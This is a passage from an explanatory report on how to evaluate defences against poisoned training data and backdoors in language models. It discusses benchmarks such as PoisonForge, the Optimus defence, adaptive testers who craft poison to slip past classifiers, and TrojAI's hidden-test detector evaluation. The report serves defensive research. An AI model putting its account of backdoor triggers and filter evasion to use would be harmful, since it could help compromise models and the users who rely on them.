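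A filter that detects most of the poison may still leave enough to compromise the model, so the developer has to train a model on the filtered data and test it. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026), for example, adds 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless ones, fine-tunes 12 models on the mixture, and tests them on separate sets of targeted and ordinary inputs. It measures how often the attack works, how often the unwanted behaviour spreads to other inputs, and how useful the model remains. Usefulness matters because a defence may lower the attack rate but leave the model bad at everything. In their review, Fendley and colleagues similarly recorded each model's performance on its normal task with and without poison.

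Finally, the evaluator should be independent of the filter, because a tool that does both jobs can miss its own mistakes. In the Optimus experiment, none of the classifiers tested as filters also graded the chatbots. However, the evaluators had been trained on the same toxic conversations that the researchers used as poison. This probably helped them recognise that poison, but it is little evidence of how well they would recognise other kinds of abuse.

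The researchers also retrained the evaluators with some of the defence's tailored replies among the harmless examples. This was reasonable, because an evaluator that has never seen such sympathetic replies may misjudge them. But a retrained evaluator may learn to treat anything written in a sympathetic style as harmless. Human labels on a sample of replies would show whether that had happened.

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), which describes a defence against backdoors, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether a model has been rude or has refused a request without good reason. The paper calls this practical and reliable compared with human evaluation, which is costly and often subjective. GPT-4o also makes errors, so the same correction and human checks apply. The test has only 218 instructions, so one wrong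 verdict changes the result by almost half a percentage point.

### Testers who know the defence

An attacker can read about a published defence and design poisoned data to get past it. In adaptive testing, the tester also knows how the defence works and tries to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves. They warn that this is difficult and slow, and that many defences look strong at first but soon fail against attacks their designers hadn't foreseen.

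Cheruvu and colleagues ran an adaptive test on Optimus, using LLaMA-2-Chat as the classifier and using canned replies. The tester knew the classifier's prompts but not which model it used. The classifier's recall fell by 2.9 percentage points on the offensive data and 1.6 on the specialised data. After the full defence, toxicity was 0.2% and 1.8% respectively.

Those results are good evidence that this attack fails, but weak evidence about an attacker who can get most of the poison past the classifier. The attack barely affected the classifier, so Optimus faced almost the same task as it had without an adaptive attacker, when the results were 0.2% and 3.0%. Cheruvu and colleagues say the attack wasn't very effective. Their test with an optimised string, which more than halved the classifier's recall, is much better evidence that the later steps can make up for missed poison.

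A developer can check the strength of a test attack by first running it against the classifier alone. If the classifier's recall hardly changes, the attack hasn't yet tested the rest of the defence. The test report should also state what the tester knew, how long they tried and which approaches failed, so that readers can judge whether the defence was strong or the tester gave up early.

Even a strong adaptive test covers only some attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and others that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from patterns that occur naturally in data. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what poison looks like, and a good adaptive test uses poison designed to violate it.

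### Keeping the test hidden

Designers can also fool themselves by adjusting a detector until it passes a familiar test. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, dealt with this by keeping its test data secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without an internet connection before returning the results. Over the whole programme, the test team produced 19,264 models, about half with backdoors.

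The detectors examined finished models rather than training data, so their scores don't apply to data filters, but they had familiar problems. They easily overfitted to the examples the teams had been given, and they kept raising false alarms on clean models because some of those models had learned accidental shortcuts that looked like backdoors.

In one round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. The official test contained only 12 models, and every backdoor in it worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors had made little difference, so a developer can't assume that they will or won't be harder to detect.

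A developer can copy the basic arrangement at small scale. One person chooses the poison and withholds some kinds of it, and the people who build the filter see only the final scores. The hidden set should include weak attacks as well as strong ones, because an attacker with access to thousands of users may be satisfied with a backdoor that works one time in five.

### Guidance and benchmarks

The NIST taxonomy is the most direct official guidance on evaluating these defences, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum score. Vassilev and colleagues write that, without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare because they rest on different assumptions and methods. The benchmarks they list include ones for jailbreaks, attacks on AI agents and the removal of knowledge from models, but none specifically for poisoned training data. *PoisonForge*, which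 appeared a year later, fills part of that gap. It measures how well poisoning works, and a developer could compare filters by applying each one to its fixed data before training.

Vassilev and colleagues also recommend measuring a defence's benefits and drawbacks together and plotting them against each other. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The two versions of Optimus that used LLaMA-2-Chat as the classifier show how much a comparison depends on which measures are used. These are their results on the offensive data. Lower is better for toxicity and perplexity, and higher is better for how well replies fit the conversation.

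| Type of healed reply | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fit with the conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canned | 0.2% | 5.96 | 0.598 |
| Tailored | 1.2% | 6.22 | 0.624 |

Canned replies do better on both toxicity and perplexity. When the third measure is included, neither version is clearly better, and the choice depends on how much the chatbot's users value relevant answers. A developer should choose the measures before seeing the results, because it is easy to pick measures afterwards that favour a preferred defence.
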